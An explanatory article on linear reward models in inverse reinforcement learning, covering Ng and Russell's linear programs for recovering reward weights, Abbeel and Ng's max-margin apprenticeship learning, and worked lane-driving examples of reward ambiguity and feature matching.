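# Linear reward models in inverse reinforcement learning

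## What is a linear reward model, and what problem does it solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which gives each situation (or state) a numerical score for how good it is, from the behaviour of someone who acts well by that score. A linear reward model assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known quantities, called features, so only the weights have to be found. In a driving problem, one feature might be whether the car is in the right lane and another whether it has just hit something, and the weights set how much each matters. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) used this assumption for problems with too many states to list one by one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) then used it as the basis of a method for learning a task from an expert's example.

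### The decision problem and its inverse

Work on IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ, a start distribution and a reward function R. In highway driving, for example, a state might include the car's lane and the gap to the nearest other car, and an action might be steering towards another lane. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

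A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy π from the start produces a random sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with a reward at each. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a single reward of 1 at step three is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

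E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ],

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

Reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for a policy of high value. That is reasonable for chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But nobody has a formula like that for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. All three examples come from Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

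*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem of working out which reward function an agent is optimising. The observer has records of the agent's behaviour over time and under varied conditions, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical surroundings. Part of the interest was biological, and the paper cites studies of horses' gaits and bees' foraging. Russell also pointed to cases where an observer knows which factors an agent balances but not how much weight each one carries. The linear model addresses almost exactly this problem.

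The other use is in engineering. In apprenticeship learning, a machine learns from an expert's demonstrations a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward. The learner has the MDP without the reward, plus the demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states that the expert passed through. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, but not that the expert succeeds.

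Instead of inferring a reward, a learner could copy the expert's actions directly through supervised learning, which is called behavioural cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that has memorised the expert's turns has no basis for choosing a road at an intersection the expert never visited, while one that has learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can still choose. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports Russell's related point that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier controls, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function carries over unchanged. Both arguments are sound, but the city example assumes that someone has already chosen speed limits and stop signs as the features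 to consider.

### Easy to name, hard to price

Abbeel and Ng use highway driving to motivate the linear form. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the kerb and further still from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Anyone who drives could write that list, but hardly anyone could say how much extra speed makes up for one more lane change, or for a gap two metres shorter. Abbeel and Ng remark that, although they can drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They concede in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a learning algorithm needs a number for every state.

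In 2004, people usually chose reward weights by guessing, training a policy, and adjusting the weights until the policy's behaviour seemed right. Abbeel and Ng called this a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. They based that claim on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots, not on measurements, but Rawat and Rust still give the difficulty of choosing a reward as a main reason for IRL twenty-two years later.

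Demonstrating a task is much easier than specifying how much weight each feature should get. People teach a young adult to drive by driving, without giving them a table of weights. In a linear reward model, the designer therefore lists the features, and the learning algorithm is supposed to infer their weights from demonstrations.

### The definition

Let φ(s) be a vector of k features of the state s, each between 0 and 1, and let w be a vector of k weights. The linear reward model is the assumption that

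R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the designer knows φ and does not know w. A negative weight marks something the expert avoids. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. Since no feature exceeds 1, the reward then always lies between −1 and 1.

Their driving simulator, for example, uses fifteen features, each either 0 or 1. Five indicate the car's position across the road: left lane, middle lane, right lane, off the road to the left, or off the road to the right. The other ten indicate the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to the nearest car length, with zero meaning a collision. When another car is in range, the reward of a state is therefore the weight for the car's position plus the weight for its distance to the other car.

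The limit on the weights only sets the scale of the rewards. Doubling every weight doubles every policy's value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But sources use different limits, which matters when comparing their error bounds. Gammelli and colleagues bound the Euclidean length of w (the square root of the sum of squares) by 1. With k features, this allows rewards as large as √k, although they say it keeps rewards within 1. For example, if two features both equal 1, weights of 0.7 each satisfy the Euclidean limit and give a reward of 1.4. Abbeel and Ng's limit rules out these weights because they sum to 1.4.

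Many authors let the features depend on the action as well as the state, and write φ(s, a). Abbeel and Ng note that this adds no difficulty, and what follows holds for either form.

### Why value becomes a dot product

The main benefit of the assumption appears when it goes into the formula for the value of a policy:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) | π ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

= w · μ(π).

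The first line substitutes the linear model for R. The second uses linearity of expectation (the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values) to move the constant weights outside the expectation. This works even though the sum has infinitely many terms, because discounting keeps the total finite. The third line names the remaining expectation μ(π). This vector holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature for an agent that follows π.

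The second step would fail for most other forms of reward. If the reward were the square of w · φ(s), for instance, the k totals in μ(π) would not determine a policy's value, because the average of the squares cannot be calculated from the averages of the features alone.

The linear form separates the environment and the agent's behaviour, which determine μ(π), from the preferences, which are encoded in the weights w. The states a policy visits depend on the start distribution, the transition probabilities and the policy, but not on w. So one simulation of a policy, long enough to estimate μ(π), is enough to estimate its value under every possible w, and the calculation for each w takes k multiplications.

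An expert's feature expectations can be estimated from demonstrations even when the expert's policy is unknown. The estimate is the discounted sum of the features in each demonstration, averaged over all demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng use this method, and in their driving experiment they apply it to a single demonstration of two minutes, or 1,200 time steps. Every recording ends at some point, but discounting keeps the resulting error small if the recording is long enough. At γ = 0.9, all the steps after the first 44 together add less than 0.1 to any feature's total.

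### Two drivers

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the two features are "in the right lane" and "collision". Driver A stays in the right lane throughout, hits another car at step three and keeps driving there. The lane feature is 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, and the collision feature is 1 once, for a total of 0.9³ = 0.729, so μ(A) = (10, 0.729). Driver B never hits anything and is in the right lane with probability 1/2 at each step, so μ(B) = (5, 0).

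| Weights (right lane, collision) | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.8) | 2 − 0.583 = 1.42 | 1.00 | A |
| (0.1, −0.9) | 1 − 0.656 = 0.34 | 0.50 | B |

The ranking flips, and we don't need to simulate either driver again to find this out. A has 5 more units of lane time than B but also 0.729 more units of collision, so A ranks higher whenever the collision penalty is less than about 6.9 times the lane reward. That ratio is 4 in the first row of the table and 9 in the second.

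Both sets of weights penalize crashing heavily, but under the first, the driver who crashes still gets the higher total reward, because a small reward collected at every step adds up to more than one large penalty. This shows why people find it hard to write weights by hand. The effect of a weight depends on how often its feature occurs, and the designer doesn't see how often that is until a policy has run.

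The dot product also discards information. Suppose driver C tosses a single coin at the start, and then either stays in the right lane forever or never enters it. C's feature expectations are (5, 0), the same as B's, so the two drivers have equal value under any weights, even though B swerves constantly and C never does. A designer who cares about swerving has to add a feature for lane changes. The state must then include the previous lane, or the feature must depend on the action, because the current position alone does not show whether the car has changed lanes.

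### What is linear and what is not

The word "linear" refers only to how the reward depends on the features. With the features fixed, doubling a weight doubles that feature's contribution to the reward, and the reward is the sum of these contributions. For a fixed policy, the value is also linear in the weights, as the derivation showed.

The features can be any function of the state. Abbeel and Ng's ten distance indicators allow a separate weight for every car length, so the reward can drop steeply at a gap of zero and stay flat beyond two lengths. A reward linear in distance could not have that shape. Features can also represent interactions. If a driver minds collisions only in the right lane, separate weights on "right lane" and "collision" cannot represent that preference, but adding a third feature equal to their product can, and the model stays linear in its three features.

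The optimal policy is not linear in the weights either. Suppose that A and B are the only policies available, and that the weight on the right lane rises from 0 towards 1 while the collision penalty takes up the remainder. B is best until the lane weight reaches about 0.127, and A is best from there on. At (0.15, −0.85), halfway between the two rows of the table, the best policy is A, by 0.88 to 0.75, rather than a compromise between the two drivers.

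Larger problems behave in the same way. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state), and at least one of them is optimal. Each policy's value is a linear function of w, so the best attainable value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Within a flat piece, the weights can vary while the optimal behaviour stays the same, but at a crease a tiny change in the weights can replace the whole policy. Inferring the weights from behaviour can therefore narrow them down to a region but not to a point. This is one source of the reward ambiguity that Ng and Russell had to deal with.

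### One feature for every state

How much a weighted sum restricts the reward depends entirely on the features, and with the right features it can represent any reward function over the states of a finite MDP. If the states are numbered from 1 to n, and feature i equals 1 in state i and 0 in every other state, then w · φ(s) equals wᵢ in state i. The weight vector is then a table of rewards with one freely chosen entry per state. The limit on the size of the weights may force the designer to divide the whole table by a constant, but this doesn't change the ranking of policies. Abbeel and Ng point out that rewards that also depend on the action can be represented in the same way, with one feature for each state-action pair.

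In this case, entry i of the feature expectations μ(π) is the expected discounted number of visits to state i, and the identity expresses a policy's value as the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. Arora and Doshi write a policy's value both this way and in terms of features. With fewer features, each entry of μ(π) is a weighted total of the same visits. For example, the "right lane" entry adds up the visits to every state in which the car is in the right lane.

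Using few features limits which rewards a linear model can express, but it also reduces the number of weights to learn. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. A full table would need a weight for each state, and learning the reward of one cell would not help the learner estimate the reward of the next. Abbeel and Ng instead divide the grid into 64 square blocks of 16 by 16 cells and use one indicator feature per block, so the learner has only 64 weights to find, each covering 256 cells. Every cell in a block must then have the same reward, so the model cannot represent a single valuable cell inside a worthless block. The true rewards in this test met that condition because Abbeel and Ng had generated them from the same 64 features.

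## How did Ng and Russell find reward weights from behaviour?

Ng and Russell started with the case in which the observer has the most information. There are finitely many states, each with its own unknown reward, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. They showed that rewards make that policy optimal exactly when they satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, so Ng and Russell also needed a rule for choosing one. They then adapted the inequalities and the rule to weighted features, and finally to recorded demonstrations.

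### Which rewards make a policy optimal

With the states numbered from 1 to n, the unknown rewards form a list R of n numbers. For each action a, a table Pₐ holds the transition probabilities. Row i gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a in state i. The expert takes one particular action in each state, and Ng and Russell call that action a₁ everywhere. This loses no generality, because a₁ is only a label and can mean braking in one state and steering left in another.

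Let V list the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward of an expert who starts there and follows the policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so

V = R + γPₐ₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix is a table of visit counts. It equals I + γPₐ₁ + γ²Pₐ₁² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i. Multiplying it by R adds up visits times reward.

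Now suppose the expert departs from the policy once, taking action a in state i and going back to a₁ from then on. The reward of state i is the same either way, since it depends only on the state, so the departure only changes where the expert goes next. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure of this kind gains anything, which is a standard result about MDPs. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to reduce optimality to the condition Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a, in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's theorem. The policy is optimal exactly when

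(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives long-run values, and the difference Pₐ₁ − Pₐ compares the states that the two actions lead to. There is one inequality for each pair of state and alternative action, and each is linear in the rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) prove a version for rewards that also depend on the action, with an extra term for the difference in immediate reward.

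For example, consider a driver on a three-lane road who always steers one lane to the right, and stays put once in the right lane. The only alternative is to steer one lane to the left, or to stay put in the left lane. Call the rewards of the left, middle and right lanes x, y and z, and let γ = 0.9. Starting from the left lane, the driver spends one step there, one step in the middle lane (which counts 0.9) and the rest in the right lane (which count 8.1 together). The left lane's value is therefore x + 0.9y + 8.1z. The middle lane's value is y + 9z and the right lane's is 10z. Comparing these values gives one inequality per lane:

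- in the right lane, z ≥ y;
- in the middle lane, 1.9z ≥ x + 0.9y;
- in the left lane, 0.9z + 0.1y ≥ x.

### Why a reward of zero always passes

Setting all three rewards to 0 satisfies these inequalities. Zero rewards satisfy those of any other problem too, because a matrix times a list of zeros is a list of zeros. If no state is worth anything, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Fischer notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any constant reward has the same effect, since a driver who earns the same in every lane has no reason to prefer one.

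Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, a term they applied to more than the zero reward. Requiring a₁ to be strictly better than every alternative rules out constant rewards, but Vaidyanath, in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. In the lane example, rewards of (0, 0, 0.001) for the left, middle and right lanes pass. So do (0, 0.5, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), although the first rewards the middle lane and the second penalises it. Multiplying a valid reward by a positive number gives another valid reward, and so does adding two valid rewards. The valid rewards therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

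Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the geometry of this set by treating the coefficients of each inequality as a point in n-dimensional space, and a valid reward as a direction with all of those points on one side. They describe a case in which only the zero reward works. Strictly, every constant reward also works, but for some policies no other rewards do. For example, if a road has two lanes and a driver changes lane at every step, although staying put is possible, this is optimal only if each lane is worth at least as much as the other. The two rewards must therefore be equal, and equal rewards don't explain why the driver keeps changing lane.

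### A linear program to choose one reward

To choose among the valid rewards, Ng and Russell looked for one that makes the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, they took the gap between the expert's action and the second-best action, and they added up these gaps over all states. They also wanted a simple reward, with zeros in most states, so they subtracted λ times the 1-norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The problem is then to maximise

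Σᵢ minₐ { (Pₐ₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R } − λ‖R‖₁,

where Pₐ(i) is row i of Pₐ and the minimum runs over all actions except a₁. The rewards must satisfy the inequalities of the theorem, and none may exceed a chosen limit Rmax in absolute value. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains that the program needs this limit because the inequalities leave R unbounded. Without it, doubling a reward with a positive score would double the score, and there would be no best answer.

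This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear once extra variables replace the minimum and the absolute values. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

In the lane example there is only one alternative action, and the three gaps add up to 3.8z − 1.8y − 2x. Raising the right lane's reward from 0 to 1 therefore adds 3.8 to the total and costs λ. Lowering the left lane's reward from 0 to −1 adds 2 and also costs λ, while doing the same to the middle lane adds only 1.8. With Rmax = 1, the program gives these answers:

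| λ | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ controls how many states get a reward. Fischer describes a critical value, λ₀ (3.8 in the example), above which the best reward is zero everywhere and below which it stays at least a fixed distance from zero. A value just below λ₀ is a reasonable choice because it gives the simplest reward that still distinguishes the expert's policy from others. For the three-lane driver, that reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere.

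This answer could easily be wrong. A driver whose true rewards are (0, 0.5, 1) behaves exactly the same way, but no value of λ makes the program return 0.5 for the middle lane. Both answers fit the behaviour equally well, so only the objective determines which one the program returns. Ng and Russell describe their criteria as "natural heuristics".

Other researchers use the same inequalities but choose among the rewards differently. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, start from a bell-curve prior belief about the rewards and pick the most probable reward that satisfies the inequalities. If that prior were centred on (0, 0.5, 1), their method would return that reward for the three-lane driver. Choi and Kim keep the linear program but add up the gaps to all the alternative actions, not only the second-best one. They found this more successful because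 the original may fail when several policies are optimal. For instance, if two actions in a state have identical effects, the smallest gap there is zero under every reward, so that state contributes nothing to the objective.

The original program can also fail when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio generated thirty random problems with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. They estimated the transition probabilities from samples and solved Ng and Russell's program with the estimates. The resulting reward often failed to make the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their own program, which finds the reward with the smallest 1-norm that keeps every gap at 1 or more, succeeded in almost all trials once it had enough samples.

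A likely reason for the difference is that Ng and Russell's constraints allow a gap of exactly zero, which a small estimation error can turn negative. But these problems were tiny, and γ was 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two ahead hardly mattered. Komanduru and Honorio also used only problems in which some reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal.

More recent linear programs still have to exclude the zero reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) excludes it by selecting a reward that most widely separates the expert from a policy known to be worse.

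### From a table of rewards to weights on features

For problems with infinitely many states, such as those with a continuous position or speed, Ng and Russell used the linear reward model. Let Vᵢ be the value function that the expert's policy would have if feature φᵢ were the whole reward. Since value is linear in the weights, the policy's value under the full reward is

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + wₖVₖ(s).

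For an expert who starts in state s, the numbers V₁(s) to Vₖ(s) are the feature expectations, which the observer can estimate by any available approximation method. The optimality condition keeps its earlier meaning. In every state s, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high after a₁ as after any other action a:

E[V(s′) | s, a₁] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a].

This inequality is still linear in the unknowns, and there are now only k of them. But there is one inequality for each state and alternative action, so with infinitely many states no computer can check them all. Ng and Russell drew a large but finite sample of states, S₀, and imposed the inequalities only at those states.

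Checking a sample doesn't by itself show that the condition holds elsewhere. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) later proved probabilistic guarantees for a related program with sampled constraints, including how many samples suffice for a given accuracy. Their formulation also covers experts who don't always take the same action in a given state, and adds a normalisation constraint to rule out trivial rewards.

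The other difficulty is that the features may not be able to express any useful reward that makes the policy optimal. With only a few features, the expert's true reward may not be a linear combination of them, and the inequalities may then be satisfied only when every weight is zero.

Suppose, for instance, that the observer of the three-lane driver has only one feature, which is 1 in the left and right lanes and 0 in the middle lane. If the feature's weight is w, the rewards for the left, middle and right lanes are w, 0 and w. The right-lane inequality becomes w ≥ 0, and the left-lane inequality becomes 0.9w ≥ w, which requires w ≤ 0. Only w = 0 satisfies both, even though the driver's behaviour is consistent.

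Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations and penalised them. Their second program chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximise

Σ minₐ p( E[V(s′) | s, a₁] − E[V(s′) | s, a] ),

where the sum runs over the sampled states, the minimum runs over all actions except a₁, and

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x otherwise.

A violation therefore lowers the objective by twice as much as a gap of the same size in the right direction raises it. Choi and Kim note that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. Since p(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x, the problem is still a linear program.

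With the single feature above, a positive weight w gives gaps of w in the right lane, 0.9w in the middle lane and −0.1w in the left lane. The penalised total is w + 0.9w − 0.2w = 1.7w, so the program returns w = 1 despite a small violation in the left lane. This reward is usable, but it doesn't make the observed policy optimal. A driver who starts in the left lane gets a value of 10 by staying there, but only 9.1 by crossing to the right lane.

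### Learning from recorded demonstrations

Usually the observer has only recordings of the expert's behaviour. The observer doesn't know what the expert would do in states the recordings never reach, so cannot check in every state whether a different action would earn more reward. Ng and Russell's third algorithm instead compares whole policies from the start state, where the expert's policy should do at least as well as any other. If episodes can begin in several states, the observer can add a dummy start state whose transitions follow the start distribution.

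The algorithm doesn't need an explicit table of transition probabilities. According to Vaidyanath, it does need a way to simulate any policy, and a method that finds an optimal policy for any reward. It then works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the recordings. Pick a random policy and estimate its feature expectations from simulated runs.
2. Find weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − other policy's value) over all the policies found so far.
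3. Find an optimal policy for those weights, simulate it, and add it to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the reward seems satisfactory.

Step 2 is again a linear program, because each value is linear in the weights. Step 3 finds the policy that scores highest under the current weights. If that policy scores much higher than the expert, the weights don't explain the expert's behaviour, and the next round has to take the new policy into account.

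In the earlier two-driver example, suppose driver B is the expert, with feature expectations of 5 for the right lane and 0 for collisions, and driver A, with 10 and 0.729, is the first policy on the list. The expert has less of both features, so the program sets both weights to −1, which makes a step in the right lane as bad as a crash. If it is possible to avoid both, the best policy for these weights does so, and its feature expectations are (0, 0).

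Once this policy is on the list, the absurd penalty on the right lane no longer improves the score, because the new driver spends even less time there than the expert. The program keeps the collision weight at −1, and every lane weight from 0 to about 0.146 now gives the same score. Of these, only the correct weight, 0, makes the expert optimal, because with any positive weight a careful driver who never leaves the right lane would earn more reward than the expert.

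O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the estimates as coarse. In O'Briant's simplified version, which adds up the differences without p, every reward comes out as −1 or 1, with 0 also possible if the objective includes a 1-norm penalty, because a linear objective over a box is largest at a corner. The original is a little less restricted, since the bend in p also allows solutions where the expert exactly ties with another policy. The lane weight of 0.146 is one such solution.

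O'Briant also warns that the procedure may not converge. Parr considers the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but still an important first step. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method still alternated between fitting weights and finding a new policy.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small simulated problems in which they knew the true reward. The first was a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and tries to reach the top-right cell, which is the only one with a reward. The episode ends there. The agent chooses among the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Given the transition probabilities and the optimal policy, the linear program had to recover the rewards of all 25 cells.

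Figures from the paper, reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, show that the recovered reward became simpler as λ increased. Shaz-5 repeated the test with a new implementation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a close approximation to the true reward. But this problem suits the method, because the 1-norm penalty encourages sparse rewards and the true reward has only one non-zero entry out of 25. Success here is little evidence of how well the method recovers rewards spread over many cells.

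Ng and Russell tested the version with features on the mountain-car task. A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. As possible rewards, Ng and Russell considered all weighted sums of 26 evenly spaced, bell-shaped functions of position. Fischer reports that the recovered reward was very close to the true one. The features suited the task because, like the true reward, they didn't depend on velocity.

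Course slides titled *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship* describe a second mountain-car test with the goal at the bottom of the valley. The true reward was 1 in the goal area and 0 elsewhere, γ was 0.99, and the features were again 26 bell-shaped functions.

To test the algorithm that learns from trajectories, Ng and Russell replaced the grid with a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The true reward was 1 in a corner square with sides of 0.2 and 0 everywhere else, and γ was 0.9. The features were a 15 by 15 array of bell-shaped functions, so there were 225 weights to find. For each policy, the algorithm used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps, long enough to cover about 96% of the total discount weight.

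According to the same slides, the optimal policy for the fitted reward differed from the true optimal policy by 3% to 10%, but Ng and Russell found no significant difference in quality when they scored both policies by the true reward. The quality comparison is the most informative result because it measures how well an agent can perform using the fitted reward. The two policies evidently disagreed where the choice of action made little difference. The comparison doesn't show that the 225 weights were close to the true reward, but they don't need to be if the agent only has to perform well.

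In all these tests the expert was a computed optimal policy, not a person. Vaidyanath lists the problems Ng and Russell left for later work, including noise in the observer's measurements and in the expert's choice of actions. For behaviour that is far from optimal overall, they suggested looking for rewards consistent with it only within particular regions of the state space. They also wanted to find rewards that make a task easy to learn, which a reward with few non-zero entries may not do.

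## How does Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learn to match an expert?

Ng and Russell wanted to find the expert's reward, but many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy that earns about as much as the expert under the expert's true reward, without identifying that reward.

A learner can do as well as the expert without knowing the reward weights w, even though nobody can score a policy by an unknown reward. A policy's value is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the policy's expected discounted totals of features such as right-lane time and collisions. If the learner's driving produces the same totals as the expert's, the two policies have the same value whatever the weights are.

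The method still computes weights because it needs them to find better policies, and Abbeel and Ng call this step inverse reinforcement learning. They warn that these weights may differ from the expert's.

### Close features give close values

Perfect matches are rare, so the method needs a guarantee for near misses. Write μ(E) for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that a policy π comes within a Euclidean distance ε of them. For any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

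|w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(E))|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖₂

≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger in absolute value than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third line holds because the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Squaring that sum gives the squared weights plus cross terms that are never negative. The learner's value therefore differs from the expert's by at most ε.

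ε is in the same units as value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, values lie between −10 and 10, so ε = 0.1 allows a loss of one hundredth of the largest possible value. The same policy satisfies the bound for all admissible weights, so the learner doesn't need w to choose it. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) states the same guarantee in terms of costs, where matching the features gives nearly the expert's cost under every cost function in the linear class.

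The bound is often pessimistic. Suppose the learner is off by 0.1 on each of 15 features. The Euclidean distance is then 0.39, but the loss is at most 0.1 when the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

A policy that matches the expert to within ε also can't be more than ε better than the expert, so a learner that matches a careless driver will be about as careless. A policy can match the expert's features without copying the expert's behaviour, as the earlier example of drivers B and C showed. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that several policies can have the same expected feature counts, so choosing among them requires a further condition.

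### The max-margin method

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded demonstrations, the max-margin method alternates between fitting weights and using a planner to find an optimal policy for them:

1. Estimate μ(E) from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀, or estimate them from simulated runs.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin t. That is, maximise t subject to w · μ(E) ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.
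4. If t ≤ ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

The two algorithms differ in step 3. Ng and Russell's algorithm adds up the expert's leads over all earlier policies, so a large lead over one terrible policy can make up for a small lead over a good one. The max-margin method maximizes only the smallest lead.

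Abbeel and Ng also use a Euclidean limit, which confines the weights to a ball instead of Ng and Russell's box, which tended to push solutions into its corners. The weights can then point in any direction, but step 3 becomes a quadratic program (an optimisation problem with a squared term) instead of a linear one. The ball contains all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the search doesn't exclude the true ones.

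Step 5 looks for a policy that scores higher than the expert's under the current weights w, which would show that w doesn't explain the expert's behaviour. The planner could choose the expert's own policy, so the policy it finds scores at least as high as the expert's under w, and therefore at least t higher than every policy already on the list. While t is above zero, each round therefore adds a new policy to the list. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the method must eventually stop if the calculations are exact. By this argument alone, the number of rounds could still be very large, but Abbeel and Ng also prove a much smaller limit, which depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

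### What the margin measures

Step 3 is the same problem that a support vector machine solves. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points by the flat boundary with the widest gap on either side. Here the points are vectors of feature expectations. The expert's vector is the only point labelled +1. Every earlier policy's vector is labelled −1, and each round adds another. The weight vector w is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Any standard support vector machine solver can therefore do step 3.

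The margin t is also the shortest distance from the expert's feature expectations to the convex hull of the feature expectations found so far. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The margin equals this distance because the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between a point and such a region is the shortest distance between them. Each new policy can only enlarge the hull.

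Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, use this geometry to restate the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. The opponent's best choice points along the gap between the learner's and the expert's vectors of feature expectations, which makes the learner's loss equal to the length of that gap. The learner therefore minimizes its worst-case loss by bringing its feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

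The region of attainable feature expectations is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner belongs to some deterministic policy. Listing all the deterministic policies is impractical, because their number is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With only 10 states and 4 actions, there are already more than a million. Instead, the planner in step 5 picks one of them each round.

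### Why the learner needs a mixture

A small example shows what the finished list of policies can and can't do. An agent chooses once, at the start, to wait, take the north road or take the south road. One feature is 1 if the agent takes the north road, and the other is 1 if it takes the south road. The three policies have feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert takes each road half the time, which is optimal if the roads are equally good. Its feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5).

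With all three policies on the list, the expert lies inside their convex hull, on the edge between the two roads, so the margin is 0 and the method stops. The stopping rule ensures that, for every possible w, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert to within ε. But which policy that is depends on w: "always north" beats the expert if only the north road gives reward, and "always south" does if only the south road gives reward. The true w is unknown. If the learner settles on "always north" and the true weights are (0, 1), it gets 0 while the expert gets 0.5.

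Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways out. A person can look at how the policies behave and choose an acceptable one, or the learner can combine them into a mixed policy, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. If the learner picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, linearity of expectation gives

μ(mixture) = λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂).

The learner can reach any point in the convex hull by choosing the probabilities. A second quadratic program finds the point closest to the expert, which is within ε once the method has stopped. In the road example, taking each road with probability 1/2 matches the expert exactly.

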